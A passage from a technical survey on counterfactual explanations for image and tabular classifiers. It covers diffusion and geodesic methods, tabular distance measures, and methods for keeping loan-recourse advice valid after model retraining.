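where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$, scaled to length 1. The vector $u$ lies on the edge of a cone around $v$, on the side nearest to $w$.

Augustin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 30°. If the two gradients are at right angles, the method's step, once scaled to length 1, is $0.87v+0.5w$. A small step in this direction still raises the explained model's score for the target class, because it is within 90° of $v$. They state that the step always raises this score, but if the gradients are more than 120° apart, $\langle u,w\rangle$ is negative and the step lowers it. This is probably rare, because two unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions are almost always close to a right angle.

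The robust model affects nearly every step. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle while generating counterfactuals for 100 images and found that it exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) produced meaningful-looking changes even for a classifier with random weights, which is a serious concern if the aim is to describe the model being explained.

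In a user study, 20 participants judged the changes meaningful in 62% of the images from the diffusion method, 48% of those from the $L_{1.5}$ method and 39% of those from an adapted image editor. But this comparison used a robust classifier, which needs no cone projection. The result supports guiding a diffusion model with a robust classifier, but gives little evidence of how well the robust gradient works for explaining an ordinary one.

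### A test on retinal photographs

Ophthalmologists have tested counterfactuals made with cone projection. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, made them from photographs of the retina, some of which showed damage from diabetes. Their ordinary classifier was 92.4% accurate and their robust one 90.0%, or 80.7% and 74.4% when healthy and diseased eyes were given equal weight. They used cone projection to base the search on the ordinary classifier while still using the robust one's clearer gradients.

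When the ordinary classifier alone guided the diffusion model, the lesions added to a healthy retina were barely noticeable. With the robust classifier or cone projection, they were clear and looked realistic. The diffusion model removed lesions even with the ordinary classifier's guidance, so the robust gradient matters more for adding signs of disease than for removing them.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers then had up to 20 seconds to pick the generated image out of each set of three, in which the other two were real. They identified the diffusion counterfactuals 36.3% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Ophthalmologists identified counterfactuals from the older method, which changes pixels directly, 90.4% of the time. The older method lacked both the diffusion model and cone projection, so most of this improvement could come from the diffusion model.

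In a second test, five ophthalmologists looked for diabetic damage in 20 real and 20 generated images. They agreed with the intended diagnosis for 81% of the real images and 78% of the generated ones. The similar rates are encouraging, but the test used only generated images that more than five people had already mistaken for real, and the sample was too small to rule out a considerable difference. Some of the participants had also helped write the study. On another kind of retinal scan, experts identified the generated images more often than they would have by chance.

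The results still depended on the weight given to distance. The preprint *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023) shows that at the chosen weight of 0.5, 14% of attempts to make a diseased eye look healthy failed to change the classifier's decision, compared with 1.4% of attempts to make a healthy eye look diseased. Raising the weight to 0.7 increased these failure rates to 27% and 4.1%. Lowering it to 0.2 removed more lesions but altered the blood vessels. Removing many lesions requires more change than is appropriate for adding a few small ones.

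### Why staying on the data manifold is not enough

If adversarial examples were always unrealistic, searching only among images that a good generator can produce would avoid them. C-CHVAE restricts its search in this way for tabular data. REVISE, an earlier method, also searches over a generator's codes but keeps pixel distance in its objective.

Theobald and colleagues tried REVISE on handwritten digits. The results were less noisy than those of a pixel search, but one image meant to become a 1 was an arbitrary symbol that the classifier labelled a 1 with at least 99% confidence. They suggest that this happens because images of different digits lie in separate regions, with unrealistic images in between, and a generator's codes compress those gaps. A code for a convincing 5 can therefore be very close to a code for a meaningless symbol. An ordinary classifier is trained on no examples from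 the gaps, so its boundary may lie anywhere in them. The search stops as soon as it crosses the boundary, which may be well before the image looks like a 1.

Such an image is "on the manifold" only in the sense that the generator can produce it. A better generator would produce fewer meaningless symbols, but it would not eliminate the problem, because an entirely realistic image can still be misclassified. Similarly, the toy applicant at $(1.6, 1.8)$ could be a real person, and stricter experts would still overrule the bank's approval.

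Theobald and colleagues got better results by training the classifier on the generator's codes instead of on images. Their method explains this new classifier, so it doesn't help anyone who needs to explain an existing one.

### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, agree with Browne and Swift that realism alone can't distinguish explanations from attacks, but argue that the right distance measure can. Their method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG), measures distance with the layers of a robust network and searches for a whole path of images instead of a single endpoint. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points under a given measure of length, such as an arc of a great circle on a globe.

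Let $h_k(x)$ be the response of the robust network's layer $k$ to an image $x$. The Jacobian $J_{h_k}$ is the matrix that gives the change in this response for any tiny change in the image. Zaher and colleagues combine several layers into

$$G_R(x)=\sum_k w_k\,J_{h_k}(x)^\top J_{h_k}(x),$$

where $w_k$ is 1 divided by the number of values in the layer, so that large layers don't dominate. For a tiny change $v$ to the image, $v^\top G_R\,v$ is its squared length. This is the weighted sum of the squared changes in the layers' responses.

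The search works on the codes $z$ of an image generator $g$, so it needs to know how long a small change in the code is. The generator's own Jacobian $J_g$ converts a change in the code to a change in the image, which gives

$$G_Z(z)=J_g(z)^\top\,G_R(g(z))\,J_g(z).$$

Mathematicians call this a pullback. Two changes to the code that used to count as equal can now have very different lengths, depending on how much each one changes the robust network's response to the image.

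A path is a list of codes $z_0,\dots,z_T$, where $z_0$ is the code of the original image. Zaher and colleagues give it the energy

$$E=\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\sum_k \frac{w_k}{\delta t}\,\bigl\lVert h_k(g(z_{i+1}))-h_k(g(z_i))\bigr\rVert_2^2,\qquad \delta t=\frac1T.$$

Minimising the energy shortens the path and evens out its steps. Suppose a path with ten steps must cover a total distance of 1 in a single layer with weight 1. Ten steps of 0.1 have an energy of 0.5, while one jump of 1 followed by nine steps of 0 has an energy of 5.

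The search has two phases:

1. It picks a real image of the target class and draws a straight line between the two images' codes. It keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the codes in between for 200 steps to reduce the energy.
2. It releases the far end and spends 300 steps minimising $E+\lambda L$, where $L$ is the explained model's loss for the target class at that end. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the search moves the far end to the point on the path that is closest to the original and still in the target class, then adds new points to the shortened path.

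The explained model and the robust network are always different networks. In the main experiments, the explained model is an ordinary VGG-19 and the robust network is a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on ImageNet.

### What makes the geodesics work

The formula for Zaher and colleagues' metric implies that adversarial changes have a short length, although they write that the metric penalizes such changes. Adversarial training makes a network respond weakly to faint patterns, and a weak response means a short length. Suppose a robust layer responds ten times as strongly to the shape of an animal's ears as to a faint texture. If both are changed by the same small amount, the squared length of the ear change is 100 times that of the texture change. If changing the texture can fool the explained model, it is then a shorter way to change the model's decision than changing the ears.

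A robust metric matches human perception in that changes people can't see have almost no length. A search for the shortest valid change would therefore favor these changes, so it needs a metric that makes them long or some other way to avoid them. The penalty used by Elliott and colleagues can detect invisible changes that fool the explained model, because it measures the responses of the model's own layers, and a change can't fool the model without altering those responses.

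PCG's protection more likely comes from where it starts its search. It begins at a real member of the target class and follows a smooth path back towards the original, so it approaches the boundary from the side where images clearly belong to that class. The other methods in the comparison start at the original image, so the first images they reach in the target class may be ones that only fool the classifier.

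One of the paper's experiments fits this reading. When Zaher and colleagues kept $\lambda$ at 0.0001, so that the energy dominated, only 37% of the endpoints stayed in the target class. Among images for which every setting succeeded, the average perceptual distance from the original was 0.05, compared with 0.21 under the usual schedule. The classifier had assigned the target class to images that had hardly changed. They were also less like real images of the target class, with an FID of 11.8 compared with 8.4.

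### Results on animals, faces and leaves

Zaher and colleagues compared PCG with four other searches through the same generator. REVISE penalises pixel distance. VSGD follows the classifier's gradient with no distance term. RSGD corrects each step using the pullback of pixel distance, and RSGD-C uses the last layer of the explained model instead. The datasets were AFHQ (cats, dogs and wild animals), FFHQ (70,000 human faces) and PlantVillage (healthy and diseased leaves). The table gives the average distance from the original to the counterfactual.

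| Method | Pixel $L_2$: animals | Pixel $L_2$: faces | Pixel $L_2$: leaves | Robust distance: animals | Robust distance: faces | Robust distance: leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 2.70 | 2.78 | 2.87 |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 2.90 | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.85 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 1.75 | 2.11 | 2.03 |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

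REVISE has the smallest pixel distance on every dataset, as expected, because it minimises that distance. Its images looked adversarial, and by the robust measure they are nearly as far from the originals as VSGD's. The table is therefore good evidence that a bad counterfactual can have a small pixel distance.

It is weaker evidence for the size of PCG's advantage, because PCG minimises a robust distance. Zaher and colleagues used a different robust network for the evaluation, but adversarial training may make both networks score counterfactuals similarly.

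PCG also did better on other measures for the animal images. Its FID was 8.3, against 12.7 for the next best method. With a robust network instead of the usual one, the FID scores were 9.1 and 28.3. Zaher and colleagues also used a robust network's responses to measure how much closer each counterfactual was to real images of the target class than to other images. The average margin was 0.74 for PCG and 0.05 for RSGD-C. In a separate test of different layers, what appears to be the same version of PCG had a margin of only 0.42, still well above RSGD-C's. PCG changed the classifier's decision for 95% of the images, and REVISE did so for 98%.

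These comparisons change the metric, the starting point and the use of a path together. Zaher and colleagues tested the metric separately by drawing paths between fixed pairs of images. Paths based on an ordinary ResNet-50 had fading and sudden jumps between classes, while those based on the robust ResNet-50 were smoother. This shows that the robust metric improves the path. Measuring how much it improves the counterfactual would require running both phases with an ordinary network's metric as well.

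They also tried combining VSGD with a robust classifier, which is closer to changing the model. On the animals, this lowered the robust version of FID from 39.7 to 16.6, while PCG scored 9.4 with an ordinary classifier. A robust model alone therefore gives much of the improvement, if the model can be replaced.

The choice of starting image had little effect. With 15 different dogs as targets for the same cat, the counterfactuals differed from each other by about a fifth as much as two random dogs do. Each counterfactual took 3.4 minutes on a high-end graphics processor, compared with 1.6 for VSGD and 5.7 for RSGD.

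PCG needs a good generator and a robust network suited to the same kind of images. The network Zaher and colleagues used is robust only to limited changes to images like those in ImageNet, and they warn that the metric may lose its meaning outside those conditions. They have tested PCG only on images.

### Steering the attack away from irrelevant features

A smooth, realistic path can still change features unrelated to the class. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ageing a woman's face, where ACE sometimes added dark patches to the chin, apparently because older men in the data more often have beards.

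Their method, CECAS, keeps ACE's attack and diffusion filter and adds a penalty. CECAS first trains a separate model to split the classifier's internal representation into factors that cause the label and "spurious" factors that merely accompany it. It then trains a second, small classifier to predict the label from the spurious factors alone. During the attack, CECAS penalises any change in this second classifier's prediction.

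On larger photographs of faces, CECAS changed the smile prediction for 97.9% of images and the age prediction for 96.2%. When Qiao and colleagues ran ACE, it changed 77.5% and 63.5%, although Jeanneret had reported success rates of at least 95% for ACE on every dataset. Different settings may explain the gap between the two ACE results, so CECAS's advantage in validity is uncertain. CECAS's images were more realistic, with an FID of 3.9 for smiles against 5.9 for ACE.

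Increasing the penalty's weight steadily lowered the success rate. Qiao and colleagues conclude that many successful changes at lower weights relied on spurious shortcuts. If so, the classifier uses those shortcuts, and an auditor might want to see them. CECAS also assumes that the causal and spurious factors are independent, which often isn't true of faces or people's finances.

PCG is meant to avoid changes that people can't see or that look unnatural, while CECAS is meant to avoid visible changes to the wrong thing. The second problem matters more for tabular data, where people can read every change.

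### Distances for tables

The scaled $L_1$ distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend is still a sensible starting point. It divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, so it doesn't depend on whether income is in pounds or thousands of pounds. If more than half of the people have the same value for a feature, such as the number of past defaults, the median absolute deviation is zero and the designer has to choose another scale.

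$L_1$ distance also makes it possible to handle whole numbers and categories exactly if the model is linear. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) turns the search into a mixed-integer linear programme, in which some variables must be whole numbers, and requires each person to belong to exactly one category of each categorical feature.

For the toy bank, suppose $x_2$ must be a whole number. Rounding the usual $L_1$ answer, $(1, 2.25)$, gives either $(1, 2)$, which the bank refuses, or $(1, 3)$, at a distance of 2. The exact search finds $(1.33, 2)$, at a distance of 1.33. CADEX's handling of categories doesn't guarantee the closest combination.

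Scaling by spread treats a change as large if it is unusual in the data, but an attacker cares about whether anyone will notice it. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, assume that an expert checks the important features of a loan application more carefully than the others. Their attack multiplies the change in each feature by that feature's importance before measuring the length of the overall change, so it tends to change features that the expert is likely to ignore. In their experiments, they use each feature's correlation with the outcome in place of the expert's judgment.

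In the toy bank example, suppose that $x_2$ is income, $x_1$ is a detail that loan officers barely look at, and income is three times as important. With importance weights of 1 and 3 and straight-line distance, the closest approved point is about $(2.39, 1.21)$, which leaves income almost unchanged. Swapping the weights gives about $(1.10, 2.18)$, which changes almost only income. The second point is a much better explanation because the bank could defend income as a reason for its decision.

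It may still be poor advice, since income is hard to raise. A feature's importance, its spread and the effort needed to change it are separate quantities, and neither Ballet's weights nor their reverse measures effort.

*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) comes closer to measuring effort. It gives the attacker a budget and assigns each change a cost, which can depend on the feature and on its values before and after. This suits recourse because moving from no qualification to a diploma may be much harder than the reverse. The paper also considers attackers who act only if the gain exceeds the cost, just as an applicant might decide that a small loan isn't worth two years of study.

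An attacker's feature weights don't carry over to counterfactual explanations, because an attacker only has to make a record look different, while an applicant has to make the change in real life. Claiming two more pets takes no effort, and forging a payslip may be easier than earning a higher salary. A bank that reused an attacker's weights would recommend whatever changes are easiest to fake.

Constraints transfer more easily. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto and colleagues let the designer specify how features must relate to each other. In lending data, for example, the monthly instalment follows from the loan's size, interest rate and length, and the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. One of their attacks adds a penalty to PGD for breaking these rules, and another uses a genetic search.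 Explanations need the same rules, since a counterfactual with an impossible instalment is useless.

Simonetto and colleagues later combined the two kinds of search in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), which runs a fast gradient attack first and uses the slower genetic search only where that fails. A recourse system could run both searches in the same order before telling someone that no valid counterfactual exists.

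Rules about a single record can't determine whether a person can get from one record to another. CADEX suggested that a 27-year-old applicant who had been in her job for less than a year should have been there for four to seven years. An applicant like that could exist, but this one would have to wait at least three years to follow the advice, and by then she would be at least 30. Recourse also needs rules that link the original record to the counterfactual, such as requiring age to rise along with years of employment.

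## Robust optimisation against changes in the model

A loan applicant may need years to follow a counterfactual explanation, and the bank will probably retrain its model in the meantime. A counterfactual that only just crossed the old decision boundary can then fail, even if the applicant follows it fully. On one view, the worst-case guarantee is therefore the most useful idea to borrow from research on adversarial examples. Under such a guarantee, every model in a stated uncertainty set would approve an applicant who followed the explanation.

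The toy bank's nearest counterfactual, $(1.6, 1.8)$, scores exactly 0. Suppose retraining may move each of the bank's two weights, 3 and 4, by up to 0.1. Under the least favourable weights, 2.9 and 3.9, the applicant at $(1.6, 1.8)$ scores −0.34, and the bank refuses them again. The nearest point that is safe against every such change is about $(1.64, 1.86)$, at a distance of 1.07 instead of 1.

For any linear model with weights $w$ and intercept $b$, the lowest possible score at $x$ is

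$$\min_{|\delta_i|\le\alpha}\;(w+\delta)^\top x+b \;=\; w^\top x+b-\alpha\lVert x\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature values. Limiting the weight changes in other ways gives a smaller drop.

| Allowed change to the weights | Lowest score at (1.6, 1.8) | Nearest safe point | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | (1.60, 1.80) | 1.00 |
| Changes add up to at most 0.1 ($L_1$) | −0.18 | (1.63, 1.82) | 1.04 |
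| Straight-line length at most 0.1 ($L_2$) | −0.24 | (1.63, 1.84) | 1.05 |
| Each weight by at most 0.1 ($L_\infty$) | −0.34 | (1.64, 1.86) | 1.07 |

The choice matters more when there are many features. For an applicant with 100 features all equal to 1, the lowest score falls by 0.1 under the $L_1$ limit and by 10 under the $L_\infty$ limit.

An ordinary search that aims for a score of 0.35 instead of 0 would also end at about $(1.64, 1.86)$, so in this example the worst-case calculation mainly gives the bank a reason to choose a margin of 0.35.

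### ROAR

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method for this problem. They call it ROAR, for "robust algorithmic recourse", and it solves

$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;\ell\bigl(f_{w+\delta}(x'),1\bigr)+\lambda\,c(x,x').$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of weight changes to guard against, $\ell$ is the loss for failing to get the favourable class 1, and $c$ is the cost. ROAR chooses an input that does best against the worst change to the weights, whereas adversarial training chooses weights that do best against the worst change to the input.

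The algorithm starts at the applicant's data and alternates between two steps:

1. It finds the weight change in $\Delta$ that most increases the loss at the current $x'$.
2. It holds the weights there and moves $x'$ a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss plus the cost.

For the toy bank, the worst weights are 2.9 and 3.9 wherever both features are positive, so ROAR amounts to an ordinary search against a slightly stricter bank. For a neural network, Upadhyay and colleagues use a method called LIME to fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the applicant, then guard against changes in that model's weights.

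Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on three real changes in data. The German Credit data have an original and a corrected version. The 2,102 Californian small-business loans date from 1989 to 2012, so later loans can stand in for new data. The records of 649 pupils come from two Portuguese schools. In each case, the researchers generated advice for a model trained on the first part of the data and checked it on a model trained on the second part. They scaled the features to unit variance and allowed weight changes of up to 0.1. The table compares ROAR with the 2017 method of Wachter and colleagues. Cost is the sum of absolute changes to the features.

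| Data and model | 2017 method: cost | 2017 method: valid on new model | ROAR: cost | ROAR: valid on old model | ROAR: valid on new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, logistic regression | 1.02 | 54% | 3.13 | 100% | 94% |
| Business loans, logistic regression | 3.57 | 31% | 3.14 | 99% | 98% |
| Pupils, logistic regression | 8.37 | 29% | 10.88 | 100% | 67% |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.55 | 47% | 1.83 | 78% | 72% |
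| Business loans, neural network | 3.78 | 52% | 4.90 | 98% | 97% |
| Pupils, neural network | 10.09 | 48% | 21.05 | 100% | 97% |

The table confirms that ordinary counterfactuals often fail after retraining and that ROAR's fail much less often. It doesn't support the claim by Upadhyay and colleagues that ROAR achieves this without a substantial increase in cost, since the cost roughly tripled on German Credit and doubled for the neural network trained on the pupil data. On the German Credit network, 22% of ROAR's counterfactuals failed even before retraining, probably because the linear approximation was poor.

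They also prove an upper bound on the extra cost, but it is too loose to reassure an applicant. One of its terms is $\sqrt{(D^2/2)\log(1/\eta)}$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two possible inputs and $\eta$ is the chance that the bound fails. At 95% confidence this term is about $1.22D$, more than the cost of the longest possible move.

Later tests found that ROAR can recommend extreme changes. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) reports that, for a neural network trained on the COMPAS bail data, ROAR's average recommended change was larger than the distance between the two most dissimilar people in the dataset.

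### Looking for the exact optimum

Some of that cost may come from the algorithm rather than from robustness itself. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may not find the best solution. One source of error is the inner step, which searches for the worst-case weights. Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari (2024), in *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, point out that when there is no formula for these weights, gradient ascent finds only a local worst case, so the advice may be optimised against the wrong model.

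The outer step can also fail to converge, because the worst model can switch as the advice changes. Under the $L_1$ limit, the worst change for the toy bank lowers the weight of whichever feature is larger. The gradient therefore changes direction abruptly where $x_1 = x_2$, and an algorithm with a fixed step size can keep crossing that line.

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, aim to find the true optimum. Their algorithm relies on the fact that under the $L_1$ limit, the worst change always puts the whole budget on one weight. With $d$ features there are only $2d$ candidates for the worst model, one for raising and one for lowering each weight. For each candidate, the algorithm finds the best advice among the points where that candidate is the worst model, and it returns the best of the $2d$ answers. The toy bank has four candidates,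 and the one that determines the answer has weights of 3 and 3.9.

Kyaw and colleagues claim to guarantee optimality for linear models under every $L_p$ limit except $L_\infty$, but their proof works only for $L_1$. Under the $L_2$ limit, the worst change alters both weights and lowers the toy applicant's score by 0.24, while the largest change to a single weight lowers it by only 0.18. Their experiments used $L_1$, so this error doesn't affect them.

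They also say that the problem is non-convex even for linear models, so a search could get stuck in a local optimum. That is wrong for the loss they tested, cross-entropy with a logistic regression. For any fixed weights, this loss plus the distance is a convex function of $x'$, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Their counterexample has a sign error, and with the sign corrected it is convex too. A standard convex solver could therefore find the optimum in one run instead of $2d$.

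In experiments, ROAR can still be far from the optimum. Kyaw and colleagues compared the "price" of the advice, defined as its loss under the worst model plus $\lambda$ times its cost. With logistic regression and the same $L_1$ limit, ROAR's price was 21% to 100% higher than the optimal algorithm's on German Credit and at least 63% higher on small-business loans. The most extreme gap, 1.04 against 0.04, is unreliable because ROAR's results there varied widely. When $\lambda$ was small, ROAR changed every feature, while the optimal algorithm changed only a few.

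With neural networks, both methods used a linear approximation, and ROAR's price on German Credit was at most 9% higher than the optimal algorithm's. The optimal algorithm averaged 188 seconds per person on German Credit and 668 on the business loans, compared with 0.3 seconds for ROAR.

Prices under the $L_\infty$ limit were much higher, by a factor of at least 18 for neural networks, but the guarantee is also stronger. With the 28 features of the business data, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.1 allows a total change of 2.8, while the same $L_1$ limit allows only 0.1. Kayastha and colleagues had already found a fast exact algorithm for linear models under the $L_\infty$ limit. It changes one feature at a time, starting with the one whose worst-case weight is largest. For the toy bank, it would raise only $x_2$, to 2.33 instead of 2.25.

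An exact solution is guaranteed to be optimal only for the set of model changes it was computed for. When Kyaw and colleagues tested advice on a model trained on later business loans, ROAR with the $L_\infty$ limit offered a better trade-off than their own algorithm at lower levels of validity. They suggest that the later model lay well outside the set of changes their algorithm guarded against.

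### Certification with intervals

An alternative is to generate a counterfactual with any search method and then check whether it is guaranteed to remain valid when the model changes. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) replaces each weight of a network with an interval, such as 2.9 to 3.1, and calculates the range of scores the counterfactual could receive. For the toy bank, $(1.6, 1.8)$ scores between −0.34 and 0.34, so it fails the test. The point $(1.64, 1.86)$ scores between 0.01 and 0.71, so every model in the set approves it.

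Verification against attacks asks the same question with the roles reversed: it fixes the weights and lets the input vary within an interval.

A network with hidden layers is harder to check because each hidden unit can be on or off. Jiang and colleagues represent each unit's state with a variable that is 0 or 1, and use a mixed-integer linear programme to find the lowest possible score across the set of models. If that score is still an approval, the advice is valid for all of the infinitely many models in the set, which testing a sample of retrained models cannot establish. They also define a stricter version in which every model in the set must reject the applicant's original data, since otherwise some models might have approved the applicant without any change.

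Two methods use this test. The first runs an existing search, tests the result, and allows a larger change if the result fails. The second, called RNCE, searches the training data for the nearest person whose data pass the test, and always finds one if one exists.

Experiments on four tabular datasets tested whether the counterfactual explanations stayed valid on 15 retrained networks. The table shows the average share that stayed valid, with the distance in brackets. The exact search also uses mixed-integer programming.

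| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Give Me Some Credit | HELOC (home loans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search, no protection | 51% (0.016) | 27% (0.039) | 76% (0.022) | 21% (0.019) |
| ROAR | 100% (0.877) | 100% (0.388) | 99% (0.199) | 100% (0.454) |
| Exact search with interval test | 100% (0.021) | 99.8% (0.035) | 100% (0.022) | 100% (0.031) |

Almost all the counterfactuals from the exact search remained valid after retraining, and they required changes 9 to 42 times smaller than ROAR's. On COMPAS, they were closer to the original inputs and far more robust than those from the gradient search without robustness protection. Counterfactuals can therefore be robust to retraining without requiring large changes, at least for small networks.

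The computing time is harder to avoid because proving robustness to model changes is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. On these networks, which had two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units, the exact search with the interval test took 1 to 19 seconds for 20 people when the set of weight changes was small. RNCE took up to 11 minutes for the same number of people when the set was larger. The bank also has to give the certifier full access to the model.

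The proof covers only weight changes within the chosen interval. If a bank fine-tunes its existing model on new data, it can measure how far the weights move, but if it retrains from scratch, the weights can end up arbitrarily far away, so no realistic limit exists. For that case, Jiang and colleagues widen the interval until all the advice for a validation group remains valid on actual retrained models. The table uses intervals chosen this way, so its results are evidence that a well-tuned margin works, but the certificate doesn't cover the retrained models themselves.

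### Probability instead of the worst case

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object to measuring model change by the change in weights. Doubling the toy bank's weights and intercept would be a large change by that measure, but it would not alter any of the bank's decisions. A limit of 0.1 on the change in weights rules out this harmless change but allows another that makes the bank refuse the applicant at $(1.6, 1.8)$.

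Hamman and colleagues propose limiting the change in the model's outputs instead. Under "naturally occurring model change", the new model's output at any point equals the old model's on average, and varies little where there are real data. They also prove that no counterfactual stays valid under every model that behaves almost like the old one, because someone can always build a model that differs only around that counterfactual. Since a worst-case guarantee over all such models is impossible, they aim for counterfactuals that stay valid with high probability. Their assumption that outputs stay the same on average also excludes a bank that becomes stricter with everyone, for instance in a recession.

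One way to measure a counterfactual's safety against changes in the model is to make many copies of it and add random Gaussian noise to each. The safety score rises with the copies' average probability of approval and falls when that probability varies more among them. This measure is adapted from RobX, a method for models built from decision trees, which moves a counterfactual towards a stable example in the training data until it passes a similar test. Randomised smoothing uses noisy copies in a similar way.

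*Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) lets the bank define the set of possible changed models by describing how it retrains. The paper's method, BetaRCE, trains a sample of models with different random seeds, settings or training data, and counts how many approve the counterfactual. From this count, it calculates a lower bound on the share of all such models that would approve the counterfactual. If the bound is too low, the method searches nearby for a more robust counterfactual.

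In one common setting, BetaRCE samples 32 models and requires 95% confidence that at least 90% of possible models would give a counterfactual the desired outcome. If all 32 do, the lower bound on that share is about 94%. If one does not, the bound falls to about 88%, so the counterfactual meets the requirement only if all 32 do.

BetaRCE works with any type of model, and the bank can train the sample of models once and reuse it for every applicant. But the guarantee holds only if future retrained models resemble those in the sample.

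*A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) introduces CROCE, the newest of these methods. CROCE trains 40 models on random resamples of the data and averages their predicted probabilities of approval for each person. This average is called the consensus. CROCE then trains a generative model of people's features at each level of consensus. To advise an applicant, it searches for the closest realistic person whose consensus is at least a chosen value $\gamma$. The bank can change $\gamma$ without retraining any model.

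The paper sometimes describes $\gamma$ as the share of models that must agree, but the average probability can differ from that share. An average of 0.7 could mean that all 40 models assign approval a probability of about 0.7, or that 28 assign it a probability of 1 and 12 a probability of 0.

The evaluation used two sets of 30 new models. One set was trained on the old and new data together, and the other, which was a harder test, was trained on the new data alone. The results for a neural network on the HELOC data were as follows:

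| Method | Distance | Valid after adding data | Valid after training on new data alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible search, no protection | 1.79 | 79.5% | 65.4% |
| RobX, low threshold | 1.39 | 92.2% | 78.6% |
| BetaRCE | 1.86 | 92.7% | 79.2% |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.7$ | 2.20 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| CROCE, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 3.25 | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| RobX, high threshold | 3.35 | 99.9% | 96.8% |

CROCE's counterfactuals were robust partly because they required larger changes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, CROCE did only slightly better than RobX at a similar distance. The comparison with BetaRCE on the Diabetes data is more favourable to CROCE. CROCE at $\gamma = 0.7$ and BetaRCE required almost the same change (0.63 and 0.62), and 90.2% of CROCE's counterfactuals stayed valid on the harder test, compared with 85.5% of BetaRCE's. Both percentages varied by 5 or 6 points between runs.

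Kostrzewa and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for CROCE. BetaRCE has one, but its 79.2% in the last column is well below the 90% it was set to achieve. The new models came from different data than the sample did, so the shortfall reflects an incorrect description of the bank's retraining rather than a mathematical failure.

### Where the methods came from

ROAR is the method most clearly influenced by adversarial robustness. Upadhyay and colleagues say that adversarial training inspired their algorithm and point out that the two objectives are similar. Kayastha and colleagues note that ROAR also relies on Danskin's theorem, published in 1967, which justifies holding the worst-case weights fixed while computing the gradient. ROAR therefore took its practical method from adversarial training, which had taken the older min-max problem from robust optimisation.

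The interval test comes from the verification of neural networks. Jiang and colleagues credit an earlier method by Prabhakar and Afzal, who used intervals to merge similar weights and make a network easier to verify. They also relate their work to methods for proving that a network's predictions are stable under small changes to its input. But the solver that does the calculation is a general tool. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat verification against attacks and the search for explanations as two uses of the same optimisation methods. They report that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware. Faster solvers could therefore help certification as much as new ideas from security research would.

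Kyaw and colleagues start from ROAR's problem but replace its training-style algorithm with convex optimisation, and they cite a standard textbook on robust optimisation when suggesting future work. The probabilistic methods draw mostly on statistics. BetaRCE uses Bayesian estimation, and Stępka and colleagues compare its guarantee to one from learning theory. CROCE combines an ensemble with a generative model. The case for adopting worst-case guarantees therefore doesn't depend on a special link between counterfactuals and attacks.

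### Whether the uncertainty sets resemble retraining

Researchers had usually chosen their own model changes to test each method, so the published scores were not comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested six robust methods on the same changes in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They trained five small networks on each of four tabular datasets, then made 200 changed versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The table shows how often the changed models disagreed with the original about people in the test data.

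| Kind of change | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a random resample of the data | 4.92% |
| Different network size | 4.69% |
| New random starting weights | 4.57% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| Different training settings | 3.10% |
| New data added | 2.18% |
| Some data deleted | 1.87% |
| Small random changes to the weights | 0.95% |

Small weight changes, the kind that ROAR and the interval test guard against, altered the fewest predictions. Kostrzewa and Zięba conclude that guarantees for such changes provide little evidence of robustness to retraining. The comparison somewhat understates the guarantees, because the weight changes in the table were random, while a guarantee covers the worst change in the set.

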